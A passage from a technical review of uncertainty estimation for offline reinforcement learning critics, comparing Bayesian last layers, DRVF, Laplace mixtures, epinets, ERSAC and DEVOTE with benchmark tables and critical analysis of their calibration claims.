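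*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* uses a diagonal covariance in practice, although its theorem concerns the full matrix Λ. Features that train together with the layer may become less correlated, which would reduce the error from ignoring correlations. *probly* uses full matrices for small datasets and diagonal ones for ImageNet, a photograph collection whose thousand categories would each need their own matrix. A Q-network has a single output, so a full matrix is practical.

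### The assumed noise level

If λ stays fixed, every spread is proportional to ν. Raising both ν and ρ from 1 to 10 in the first two-feature example changes the spreads from 0.10 and 0.71 to 1.0 and 7.1. Every bound becomes ten times as wide, although the data and the order of the pairs are unchanged. If ν alone rises to 10, the data count for less against the prior and the spreads become 0.71 and 1.0, so the pair with 100 records looks almost as uncertain as the pair with one.

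The noise level ν is hard to choose for a value function. In a deterministic simulator with a deterministic policy, the rewards and next states contain no noise, so the errors in the targets come from the network's own estimates. In other tasks the noise varies between states, but the formula uses a single ν for all of them. Harrison and colleagues learn ν during training, which fits it to the average squared error on the training labels.

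The weight on the KL term has a similar effect. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* writes its loss as the average squared error plus the KL term, without dividing the KL term by the number of labels. Taken literally, this loss is equivalent to assuming a ν of about 700 when there are a million transitions. The spread would then depend on the proportion of the data in each direction but would not shrink as the dataset grew.

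### Measured calibration

Most of the available measurements come from supervised learning, where the labels do not depend on the model. Harrison and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
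|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| Variational last layer | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Laplace was about as well calibrated as the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was the worst of the four, with an average calibration gap of 21 percentage points. The variational layer matched the ensemble on CIFAR-100 and was worse on CIFAR-10.

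The ensemble had a better log-likelihood than the variational layer on each of six small regression datasets, whose labels are numbers, as in value learning. This score depends on both the accuracy of a prediction and the width of its stated uncertainty. The gap was small on four datasets and large on the other two. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.58 for the ensemble and 1.37 for the variational layer on the energy data, and 0.35 and 1.29 on the yacht data. The exact closed-form layer beat the variational one on two datasets, lost on three and tied on one, so exact inference is not reliably better once the network learns its own features.

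Variational fitting had 41% to 58% lower regret than closed-form regression on learned features in a bandit problem. The agent had to learn which of five actions is best at each point of a disc. But the task has no TD targets, and regret does not measure coverage.

The most direct measurements of coverage come from models that predict how a physical system will move. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, trained variational last layers on 18 simulated systems and fed each model's predictions back into it. With the standard loss, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true states were far too narrow for a swimmer carried by currents, where they contained 62%, and slightly too wide for a point circling at varying speed, where they contained 95%.

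A single noise level can distort bounds, as it did for the circling point. About 82% of the training samples came from the slow parts of the loop. The model made larger errors in the fast parts, and these raised the noise estimate for the whole loop. Brunzema and colleagues replaced the standard loss with one that grows linearly for large errors rather than quadratically, and scored predictions along whole stretches of movement. Coverage became 88% for the swimmer and 85% for the circling point.

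Accurate one-step predictions did not guarantee accurate long-range ones. On recordings of a balancing robot, the model trained with the loss that gave the best one-step results had a median error of 0.200 after 100 steps. Training the model on its own continued predictions reduced this error to 0.021. TD learning also fits one step at a time, although a value function has to predict rewards over hundreds of steps.

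Brunzema and colleagues widened intervals that were too narrow by increasing the weight of the KL term. On the circling point, good coverage required ten times the usual weight with one of their losses and a thousand times with another, and accuracy fell slightly. They recommend choosing the weight using held-out data. An offline agent has no such data for the value of a new policy, because the recorded returns come from the behaviour policy.

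## How is a small ensemble combined with a Bayesian last layer?

Samples from a single Bayesian last layer reflect uncertainty about the final weights but not about the features. Training a few networks separately, each with its own Bayesian last layer, gives samples that can reflect both. The last layers add little to the compute the networks already need.

### Variance within and between networks

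Suppose there are M networks, and the last layer of network j gives an action's value a mean of mⱼ and a variance of vⱼ. A program picks one network at random and then draws one last layer from that network's distribution. The variance of the resulting value is

Var(Q) = [ v₁ + … + v_M ] / M + [ (m₁ − m̄)² + … + (m_M − m̄)² ] / M

where m̄ is the average of the means. The average of the vⱼ is the within-network variance, and the variance of the means is the between-network variance.

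For example, suppose three networks have means of 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The within-network variance is 1 and the between-network variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67, so the total variance is 3.67 and the standard deviation is 1.91. Dividing by M − 1 = 2 instead of M = 3 estimates the variance over all networks that the same training could produce. The between-network variance is then 4, the total is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24.

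Drawing 1,000 last layers from each of three networks would determine the within-network variance almost exactly (the last-layer formula gives it without any draws), but the between-network variance would still be estimated from only three means. If the means are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 estimated from three networks has a 90% confidence interval of 1.2 to 8.8. With ten networks and the same estimate, the interval would be 1.5 to 3.3. Treating the 3,000 draws as independent would put the error in the estimated spread at about 1%, which is far too low. A few networks with many samples can therefore replace a large ensemble only if most of the uncertainty lies within the networks.

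Drawing more samples from each network lowers a bound that uses the lowest sampled value, just as adding ensemble members does. With the three networks above, the average minimum is about 9.4 with two samples per network, 8.5 with ten and 7.5 with a hundred. Nearly all of these minima come from the network whose mean is 10. The extra samples add no information about how much networks differ.

### How DRVF works

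DRVF is the algorithm that Yu, Bai and colleagues introduced in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*. It uses 2 to 5 critics on the locomotion tasks, each with a Bayesian last layer and a diagonal covariance. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of recorded transitions. For each next state s′, the current policy picks an action a′.
2. Every critic has a slowly updated copy for computing targets. The program draws n values for (s′, a′) from each copy and keeps the lowest of all M × n values.
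3. The reward plus γ times this lowest value is the target y, and all critics train on it.
4. The policy also picks actions in the recorded states themselves. The critics' loss includes a term that rewards disagreement about these actions.
5. The policy trains to choose actions whose lowest sampled value is as high as possible.

As in SAC-N, there is also a small bonus for acting randomly. The loss for each critic is

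η_q · [ (Q(s, a) − y)² + KL ] − η_ood · Std[ Q(s, a_π) ]

The recorded action is a, and a_π is the policy's action in the same state. Std is the standard deviation of the sampled values, and the weights η_q and η_ood determine how much each part of the loss counts. The KL term keeps the last-layer distribution near its prior.

As described earlier, the shared target can turn an intended penalty into a bonus, and the spread does not include uncertainty about later steps. DRVF differs from EDAC mainly in how it creates disagreement. EDAC pushes the critics' gradients apart at recorded actions, while DRVF pushes the sampled values apart at the policy's actions. DRVF does this so that a few networks can cover the range of plausible values that would otherwise require many.

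### Scores and costs on locomotion

Yu and colleagues report an average score of 83.9 over 15 locomotion datasets, against 82.9 for EDAC and 82.5 for SAC-N. The size of the lead over EDAC is uncertain. The 15 EDAC scores in their table average 82.1, which would make the lead larger. But their rerun of EDAC scored only 12.6 on the random hopper data, where An and colleagues had reported 25.3. Using 25.3 instead would raise the EDAC average to 83.0.

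DRVF averages 95.7 on the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, about two points above EDAC and three above SAC-N. A large part of the gain comes from the medium-replay walker2d data, where DRVF scores 96.1, EDAC 85.7 and SAC-N 78.7. DRVF does worse on the random walker2d data, scoring 7.4 against 17.6 for EDAC and 21.7 for SAC-N. The DRVF and EDAC scores are averages over five training runs, and the SAC-N scores come from An and colleagues' paper.

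The costs below are for the medium datasets and a Tesla P40 graphics card. Times are in seconds per epoch.

| Task | SAC-N | EDAC | DRVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 2.9M parameters, 19.4 s | 2.9M, 24.9 s | 1.5M, 33.4 s |
| walker2d | 5.7M parameters, 17.5 s | 2.9M, 24.5 s | 1.5M, 33.8 s |
| hopper | 135.8M parameters, 117.1 s | 13.7M, 25.5 s | 1.5M, 33.1 s |

On hopper, DRVF has about a ninth as many parameters as EDAC and a ninetieth as many as SAC-N with 500 critics. It takes less than a third as long as SAC-N but 30% longer than EDAC. On the other two environments it is the slowest of the three, and on walker2d it takes almost twice as long as SAC-N. A graphics card can run ten or twenty small critics in parallel with little extra time, whereas DRVF spends time sampling last layers and evaluating additional actions. Yu and colleagues usually sample ten policy actions per recorded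 state for the disagreement term.

A ninefold drop in parameters also doesn't necessarily cut memory use ninefold. In An and colleagues' tests, EDAC with 50 critics used only half a gigabyte more than SAC with two, so DRVF would save about that much if its other memory needs were the same. The saving would matter more with larger networks, whose weights take up a greater share of the memory.

### Results on antmaze

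For the antmaze tasks, Yu and colleagues switched to independent targets, following Ghasemipour and colleagues, and used up to ten critics. They compared DRVF with IQL, which evaluates only recorded actions. The MSG scores come from Ghasemipour and colleagues' own tests, which used four ordinary networks.

| Antmaze dataset | DRVF (critics) | IQL | MSG, 4 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 94.2 (5) | 88.6 | 98.6 |
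| umaze-diverse | 59.4 (10) | 63.6 | 76.6 |
| medium-play | 65.2 (10) | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| medium-diverse | 56.2 (10) | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Average | 68.8 | 74.8 | 85.3 |

DRVF beat IQL only in the easiest maze. MSG with four ordinary networks did better than DRVF with five or ten Bayesian ones on every dataset. However, MSG's scores are the best of eight settings for each dataset, and some settings include a CQL term. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last layer, but it gives no sign that posterior samples make up for having too few networks on tasks where the spread matters most.

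The prior may be part of the problem. Yu and colleagues replaced each antmaze reward r with 4(r − 0.5), so every step that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of −2. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never reaches the goal has a value near −200. The last-layer weights have a prior mean of 0, so the KL term pulls value estimates towards 0, which here is the value of an action close to the goal. Nobody has tested whether a lower prior mean would help on antmaze.

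### Which part of DRVF replaces the missing critics?

Yu and colleagues tested versions of the algorithm with parts removed or replaced, using the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. They also tested PBRL, an earlier method that trains ordinary critics and penalises unfamiliar actions, with as few critics as DRVF uses.

| Version | Critics | hopper, medium | walker2d, medium | halfcheetah, medium | Average, nine datasets |
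|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRVF | 3–5 | 102.0 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 95.7 |
| DRVF without the disagreement term | 3–5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 70.0 | 39.7 |
| DRVF without the term, more critics | 10–50 | 100.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 95.1 |
| DRVF with disagreement at random actions | 3–5 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| PBRL | 3–5 | 25.2 | 89.2 | 59.8 | 80.4 |
| PBRL with the disagreement term | 3–5 | 102.2 | 91.1 | 60.3 | 89.1 |

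Without the disagreement term, five critics with Bayesian last layers failed on medium hopper data. They needed 50 critics, as many as EDAC, to reach a score of 100.9. On medium walker2d data they needed 20, twice as many as EDAC. With the term, five ordinary critics in PBRL scored as well as DRVF on medium hopper. The Bayesian last layer was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for using few critics on medium hopper, the task that had required the largest ensembles.

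Fifty critics are still far fewer than SAC-N's 500, and Yu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the Bayesian posterior alone is enough for good performance. However, DRVF's settings for medium hopper include layer normalisation, and LB-SAC had already solved that task with 25 ordinary critics by combining layer normalisation with large batches. The Bayesian layers may contribute more on halfcheetah, where DRVF scored 9 to 14 points higher than PBRL with the same term and the same number of critics. But PBRL also differs from DRVF in its targets and penalties, so a fair test would replace only DRVF's Bayesian last layers with ordinary ones.

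The disagreement term's effect depends heavily on which actions it is applied to. When Yu and colleagues applied it to random actions, the average fell to 15.0, well below the score without the term, and the values diverged on halfcheetah and walker2d. An accurate measure of uncertainty should be large at any unfamiliar action, including random ones. The term seems to work because it lowers the minimum at the actions the policy currently prefers, much like CQL, which lowers the value estimates of the policy's actions directly.

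The number of samples per critic mattered less. Two were enough on the medium walker2d data, but the medium-replay hopper data required more for stable results. Adding critics made training steadier, and results were good from about five critics. Yu and colleagues also tried ensembles with dropout, which switches off random units to produce different estimates from one network. With five critics, these ensembles failed in every setting tested, with either DRVF's disagreement term or EDAC's.

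### Plots of the spread

To check the uncertainty estimates, Yu and colleagues trained DRVF and PBRL on medium-replay data, then computed the spread for state-action pairs from that data and from the expert dataset, whose pairs should be unfamiliar. They projected the pairs onto a plane and drew contour maps of the spread. DRVF's spread was mostly low around the training pairs and high around the expert pairs, while PBRL's map matched the two groups less well.

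The maps are evidence that DRVF can distinguish some unfamiliar pairs from familiar ones. They contain no true values, so they cannot be used to check coverage. They also do not show how fast the spread grows away from the data, because the t-SNE projection preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

### How the tuning weights set the spread

A simple case shows how the loss determines the size of the spread. Suppose a fraction p of the recorded pairs have the same single feature as the policy's action, so all of these pairs have the same sampled values. A spread of σ adds pσ² to the average squared error. Leaving out the KL term, the part of the loss that depends on σ is

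η_q · p · σ² − η_ood · σ

which is smallest at

σ = η_ood / (2 · η_q · p)

Doubling η_ood doubles the spread even if the data don't change. Recording four times as much of the same behaviour leaves p unchanged, so the spread stays the same, whereas the last-layer formula would roughly halve it. The spread is still larger where p is small, so it can rank actions by how well the data cover them, but its scale depends on the ratio of two tuning weights.

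In DRVF's published settings for locomotion, η_ood/η_q ranges from 0.02 on some halfcheetah datasets to 3 on two hopper datasets, a factor of 150. On antmaze it is 5 or 10. Rewards and features differ between tasks, so the spreads need not differ by as much as the ratios. But the ratio also varies across the three main hopper datasets, which share a reward function, with values of 0.06, 0.6 and 3. Yu and colleagues also varied the number of critics, the weight decay and the use of layer normalisation between datasets. An offline user would have no returns from the new policy to help choose any of these settings.

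The term does not distinguish added variance within networks from added variance between them, so a critic can satisfy it by widening its own last-layer distribution, even if all critics have the same mean. Yu and colleagues do not report the two variances separately, so it is unclear whether DRVF's few networks learn different value functions or only add more noise to similar ones.

### The claim about the true posterior

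Yu and colleagues state that minimising DRVF's loss can recover the true Bayesian posterior of the value function. They rely on D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, who studied ensembles whose members push each other apart during training. For a member with weights wᵢ, the direction of each update is

∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here k is a kernel that is 1 when two members are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The left-hand term moves the member towards weights that fit the data and the prior, and the kernel term moves it away from the other members. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the distribution of members converges to the true posterior as their number goes to infinity. In a one-dimensional test, ensembles with repulsion between functions matched a reference posterior more closely than ordinary ensembles did, particularly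 in gaps between the data. Repulsion can therefore improve uncertainty estimates, but the convergence theorem does not apply to DRVF for several reasons.

The gradient of the standard deviation, which pushes the sampled values apart, is not the force the theorem requires. Yu and colleagues point out that the variance of the sampled values is proportional to a sum of logarithms of kernels. The theorem requires the gradient of a sum of kernels, divided by that sum. For two sampled values a distance x apart and the kernel exp(−x²), the theorem's force on each value is 0.54 at a distance of 1 and 0.0007 at a distance of 3. The gradient of the standard deviation is 0.5 at both distances, so it keeps pushing the values apart at any distance.

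DRVF also leaves the strength of the repulsion as a free parameter, while the theorem fixes it. If the posterior is normal and the repulsion is c times too strong, the variance across members ends up c times too large. D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsion between functions acts on batches of training inputs, whereas DRVF's acts on the policy's own actions, which have no labels. Their limit also requires infinitely many members, and DRVF has only two to five critics.

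The claim conflicts with another part of the same paper. Yu and colleagues note that maximising the usual variational objective gives the true posterior if the chosen family of distributions includes it. DRVF's loss adds a reward for spread to this objective, which in that case must move the solution away from the posterior. The reward could still be useful, since a diagonal covariance and a spread that leaves out errors in the targets may make the bounds too narrow. Only a comparison with actual returns could show whether it widens them by the right amount.

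Even an exact posterior is only as good as the assumed noise and prior. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found that Bayesian deep Q-learning performed better when they made the posterior artificially narrow. In theory the unmodified posterior should do best, so they argue that researchers should work on better priors and noise models, not only on more accurate approximations.

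### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

Researchers have tested the same combination more thoroughly in supervised learning, where held-out data make calibration easy to measure. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) fits a last-layer Laplace approximation to each of several trained networks and averages their predictions with equal weights. With five image classifiers, this raised memory use from 55 to 58 MB and the time for a set of test predictions from 3.80 to 4.04 seconds. Fitting the last layers and tuning the prior took 156 seconds.

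The classifiers were trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and then tested on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those categories, so every answer was wrong. An ordinary network's average confidence in its answers was 77.5%, compared with 62.8% for the ensemble of five, 60.5% for one network with a Bayesian last layer and 52.3% for the mixture. The mixture was also best at separating familiar from unfamiliar pictures. It was more confident about a random familiar picture than about a random house number 96.2% of the time, followed by the ensemble at 95.4% and the single Bayesian network at 93.6%.

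On artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images, one network with a Bayesian last layer was better calibrated than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Eschenhagen and colleagues chose the prior so that average confidence on 2,000 images from the test set was close to the accuracy, and they did not correct the ordinary ensemble this way. On ImageNet, they combined three networks with Bayesian last layers. This mixture was better calibrated than the ordinary ensemble on badly degraded images but worse on mildly degraded ones. They suggest that the ordinary ensemble was already well calibrated on the mildly degraded images and that adding Bayesian last layers made it underconfident.

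Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, 2025) examined how the benefit of a Bayesian last layer depends on the number of networks. They trained each model 30 times and formed ensembles of up to 20, with and without last-layer Laplace approximations. The table gives the expected calibration error on ordinary test images (lower is better).

| Networks | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Bayesian last layer | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, Bayesian last layer |
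|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.082 |

Adding a Bayesian last layer to a single network cut its calibration error by at least half. Adding it to an ensemble of five networks made calibration worse on both datasets, and with 20 networks the calibration error was 1.7 to 2.4 times that of the ordinary ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues used 200 samples, by which point the results had stopped improving, so too few samples cannot explain the worse calibration. Shrinking the last-layer covariances improved the log-likelihood of every Laplace ensemble on which they tried it, which suggests that the within-network variance was too large.

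Jordahn and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that they tuned each network's prior separately, and an ensemble of individually calibrated models can be underconfident. The variance formula shows why for numerical predictions. Suppose each network's error has variance v, each last layer estimates this variance correctly, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5. In a large ensemble, the between-network variance is then 0.5v, which brings the total predicted variance to 1.5v. But averaging the networks cancels the errors they do not share, so the error of the mean has a variance of only 0.5v. The predicted standard deviation is therefore 1.7 times too large, even though every network is calibrated. Calibrating each critic separately before pooling them would have the same effect on a value function.

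Regression is closer to value learning than image classification is, and Jordahn and colleagues included one regression task, predicting an energy of small molecules. The Bayesian last layer made almost no difference on this task. With one network, the calibration error was 0.051 without the layer and 0.047 with it, and with 20 networks it was 0.134 in both cases. Calibration got worse as the ensemble grew, even though the average prediction error fell by more than a third.

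In ensembles of 10 or 20, the last layers still gave a small advantage on unfamiliar data but made predictions on familiar data worse. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a Bayesian last layer when memory limits the number of networks, and adding ordinary networks otherwise. An offline agent with two to five critics is in the range where their results are mixed. Unfamiliar actions matter more than familiar ones for such an agent, which favours the extra variance from a Bayesian last layer, but TD targets make a value function's errors different from a classifier's.

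### Related designs from 2026

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies a similar mixture to running an electricity grid. It trains M critics and draws K samples from each by dropout, which gives M × K estimates of the full distribution of returns. A repulsive term keeps the critics from becoming too similar. Unlike DRVF's term, it acts on the critics' mean return estimates, so making one critic's samples noisier is not enough to satisfy it. The method's success may depend on the task, since dropout ensembles failed in Yu and colleagues' locomotion tests.

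A comparison on a much larger model suggests that training a second network can work better than sampling from a last-layer posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures how far two versions of SmolVLA, a robot policy with 550 million parameters, disagree. The second version was either a separately trained network or a sample from a last-layer Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance. Two separate networks gave much better calibrated scores and were faster to train, since fitting the Laplace approximation took about five hours per model on an RTX 4090. SmolVLA predicts actions rather than values, and the test did not combine the two methods. Even so, a Bayesian last layer does not always take as little compute on a large model as it does on a small Q-network.

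## Can one network replace the ensemble?

A Bayesian last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features, and the designs in the previous section use extra networks to restore it. Researchers have also tried to get the whole spread from a single network. Some add a random vector to the network's input, so that each vector selects a different value function. Others train a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and use the prediction error in place of the spread.

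### The epinet

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduced the epinet, a small network that takes a random input and attaches to an ordinary "base" network. For a Q-function, the combined estimate is

Q(x, z) = μ(x) + L(φ(x), z) + P(φ(x), z)

Here x is a state and an action, μ(x) is the base network's estimate, and the features φ(x) usually come from its last hidden layer. The index z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The tests by Osband and others described below use between 2 and 30 of these numbers. L is the trainable part of the epinet, and P is the prior, which is similar in size to L and has fixed random weights.

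For each batch of data, the program draws one or more values of z and minimises the usual squared error for each. At a recorded pair, the estimate has to match the label for every z, so L learns to cancel P. Suppose the label is 10, the base network estimates 10, and P adds 2 for one z and −1 for another. L then learns to add −2 and 1, and both totals are 10. At an unfamiliar pair, P might add 3 and −2 while L, generalising from the data, adds only −1 and 0.5, so the two estimates differ by 3.5.

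The epinet's training errors do not change the base network's features. Osband and colleagues found that this gave better results on new data, and it also means that an epinet can supplement an already trained network. As with a Bayesian last layer, the program computes the features once, and each further sample takes only a pass through the small epinet.

If the network is trained on the same labels for every z, all the resulting value functions fit the same noise, as the members of an ordinary ensemble do. Osband and colleagues avoid this by giving each record i a fixed random unit vector cᵢ and adding a multiple of cᵢ · z to its label. They prove that, for a linear model with known noise and a known prior, the distribution over functions converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the dimension of z grows.

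The length of z thus matters much as ensemble size does. In the linear case, the weights can vary in at most as many directions as z has entries. With 256 features and eight entries in z, the spread is zero along at least 248 directions, compared with 252 for five ensemble members that share their features. Practical epinets are nonlinear, so this exact count does not apply to them.

P's input also matters. If P receives only the base network's features, then, like a Bayesian last layer, it misses unfamiliar actions with familiar features. In their test on photographs, Osband and colleagues therefore included small random networks that process the image directly.

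### Epinets against large ensembles

The original comparisons used classifiers. For the Neural Testbed, a set of artificial problems whose labels come from random neural networks, the epinet's trainable part had two hidden layers of 15 units, and z had eight entries. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues froze a trained image classifier and added an epinet with one hidden layer of 50 units and a z of 30 entries. On both benchmarks, the epinet beat an ensemble of 100 networks at joint prediction, which means giving probabilities to several labels at once, and used fewer weights than two networks. On ImageNet, adding the epinet left the classifier's ordinary accuracy about the same.

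*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses an epinet as the Q-function of a DQN agent. The agent draws one epistemic index z at the start of each episode and follows the value function given by that z for the whole episode. The TD target for each z uses the next state's value under the same z, as in an ensemble with independent targets.

The researchers tested the agent on a bandit problem with 1,000 actions and rewards generated by a random network. Over 50,000 steps, the epinet had less regret than large ensembles. They also tested it on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement learning tasks that each test one ability. There, the epinet did about as well as large ensembles with orders of magnitude less compute, even though its z had only two entries.

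The methods differed most clearly on DeepSea, a bsuite task in which the agent descends a grid and reaches the reward only if it makes the right choice at every step. With 50 rows, only one of about 10¹⁵ action sequences succeeds. Only the epinet and an ensemble with a fixed random prior for each member reliably solved large versions. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights performed much like an ordinary DQN.

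The epinet was more sensitive than the other methods to changes in the size of the rewards. To set the prior's scale, the researchers ran a random policy for 100 steps and used the data from those steps to give the prior values a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The initial spread is therefore a design choice, and the spread far from the training data still depends on it after training. An epinet can produce any number of samples, and their standard deviation can serve as the spread in a lower bound. But regret and bsuite scores measure how well an agent explores and don't test whether that spread is accurate.

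### An epinet in offline learning

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the critics of SAC-N with an epinet. Its algorithm, ERSAC, applies to tasks with a short list of possible actions. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, whereas ERSAC puts a bound on the value of the policy as a whole:

bound = π · m − κ √(πᵀ Σ π)

Here π is the vector of the policy's action probabilities, m is the vector of mean value estimates, Σ is the covariance matrix of those estimates, and κ serves the same purpose as β.

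Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time. One value function estimates their values as 12 and 8, and another as 8 and 12. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action and values the policy at 8. But the policy is worth 10 under both value functions, so ERSAC subtracts nothing. Accounting for how errors in different actions' values are related can thus avoid unnecessary pessimism.

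In the fastest version of ERSAC, the epinet's output is linear in z, so the program does not have to sample z. Each action a has a vector v(a), the sum of a trainable part and a fixed one, and its value estimates are m(a) + v(a) · z. The spread of these estimates is the length of v(a), and the covariance between two actions' estimates is the dot product of their vectors.

The table shows results on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. The returns are averages over datasets from three behaviour policies with different attitudes to risk, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 100. The times are for 100,000 recorded transitions.

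| Method | 1,000 transitions | 10,000 | 100,000 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 69 | 93 | 98 | 0.35 |
| ERSAC, ensemble | 97 | 101 | 104 | 0.56 |
| ERSAC, epinet with sampling | 97 | 100 | 107 | 0.60 |
| ERSAC, epinet without sampling | 97 | 102 | 106 | 0.10 |

ERSAC also scored 97 with an ensemble, so the large gain on the smallest dataset came from the new bound. Replacing the ensemble with an epinet hardly changed the returns. It cut the running time by more than 80% when the program computed the spread exactly, but with sampling the epinet was slightly slower than the ensemble.

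On five Atari games, the epinet without sampling averaged 64.0, compared with 61.8 for ERSAC with an ensemble and 52.2 for SAC-N. CQL and IQL, which used no ensemble, both averaged 63.8. (The paper calls these figures returns, but they must be rescaled, because it reports about 80 for Pong, where the highest possible return is 21.) With three training runs per game and standard deviations of about 5, the small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

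Replacing the ensemble with one network does not fix the problems caused by a shared target. In ERSAC, all values of z learn from one pessimistic target, so the spread leaves out uncertainty about later steps. According to the paper, the basic loss could also make the estimates for all z collapse to a single value, so the spread depends on safeguards such as the fixed prior, early stopping and noise in the labels. The prior receives only the base network's features, so it can miss the same unfamiliar states as those features.

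ERSAC sets κ so that 90% of the value vectors lie inside an ellipsoid, which makes κ 2.1 with two actions and 2.8 with LunarLander's four. If a single policy's value were normally distributed, it would fall below such a bound only 1.6% of the time with two actions and 0.3% with four, rather than 10%. The paper did not compare the bounds with actual returns. ERSAC also requires a list of actions, which rules out the hopper and antmaze tasks in their usual form. It therefore has not shown that an epinet can replace an ensemble on the tasks where large ensembles helped most.

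### Why deep epistemic value functions fail

Methods of this kind often work on one task and fail on another. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) traced such failures to three causes in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* and built an exploration algorithm, DEVOTE, to correct them. Their networks also combine a trainable part with a fixed random prior, but in their calibration test z is a number from 1 to 10 that selects one of ten priors.

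The first cause is the choice of prior. Most researchers use a random network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such a prior is nearly linear over the range of their test data. A trainable network that cancels the prior on two separate clusters of data therefore tends to cancel it between them too, so the spread disappears in the gap even though there are no data there. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks had the same fault.

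They replaced this prior with a sum of m random cosine waves:

g(x, z) = √(2/m) · Σ cos(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each z has its own random frequencies ωᵢ and shifts bᵢ. With many waves, the prior behaves like a random function whose values at points a distance r apart have correlation exp(−r²/2ℓ²). The user chooses the length scale ℓ, which determines how far a recorded value affects the estimates around it. In exact Bayesian regression with this prior and one noise-free record, the spread would be 47% of its initial size at a distance of ℓ/2 from the record, 80% at ℓ and 99% at 2ℓ.

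With the cosine prior, the spread grew with distance from the data and stayed wide between the clusters. The choice of prior can therefore change calibration even when the trainable network and the number of priors stay the same. The comparison favours the cosine prior, though, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew the test function from a Gaussian process, the kind of process that the cosine prior approximates. Using this prior on a robot requires choosing ℓ and a meaningful distance between states, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that simple smoothness assumptions may be inadequate when there are many input dimensions.

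The second cause is TD learning. If the value estimate is the sum of a trainable network f and a prior g, then f effectively learns from the reward

r + γ g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

The last two terms have nothing to do with the task, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues argue that they act like noise in the targets. Their remedy, temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, splits the trainable network into three parts with separate losses:

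- The base b learns the mean value from real rewards by ordinary TD updates.
- The corrector c learns to cancel the prior at recorded pairs. The residual g + c is then near zero on the data and can be large elsewhere.
- The third part, h, learns the discounted sum of the residuals that the policy will meet later.

Uncertainty thus passes back through time as it does with independent targets, but the prior no longer interferes with the mean.

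Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested TUD learning on a cart that must swing up and balance a pole. They fixed a partly trained policy, learned its value function from its own data, and compared the estimates with simulated returns. At every length scale they tried, TUD's spread correlated more strongly with the actual value errors than the spread from ordinary TD learning did. TUD's spread also separated familiar from unfamiliar states better, and its estimate of the starting state's value was closer to the simulated one. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark score, but the correlation shows only that larger spreads tend to go with larger errors, not that the spreads are the right size, because halving every spread would leave it unchanged.

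The third cause is that the target of exploration keeps changing. Once the agent visits a region, the uncertainty there falls, and the networks have to adapt. In a U-shaped maze, a growing fraction of the networks' units became inactive and exploration stalled. Moving the weights partway back to random values at regular intervals prevented this. This problem probably matters less offline, where the dataset does not change.

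The full DEVOTE algorithm no longer represents a distribution over value functions. It passes back the absolute value of each residual, so positive and negative errors at different steps cannot cancel. For example, without discounting, the sum of ten independent, normally distributed residuals with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 3.2, while the sum of their absolute values averages 8.0. DEVOTE also rescales the mean value before adding this bonus. The result ranks actions for exploration, but it isn't an upper confidence bound that holds with a known probability.

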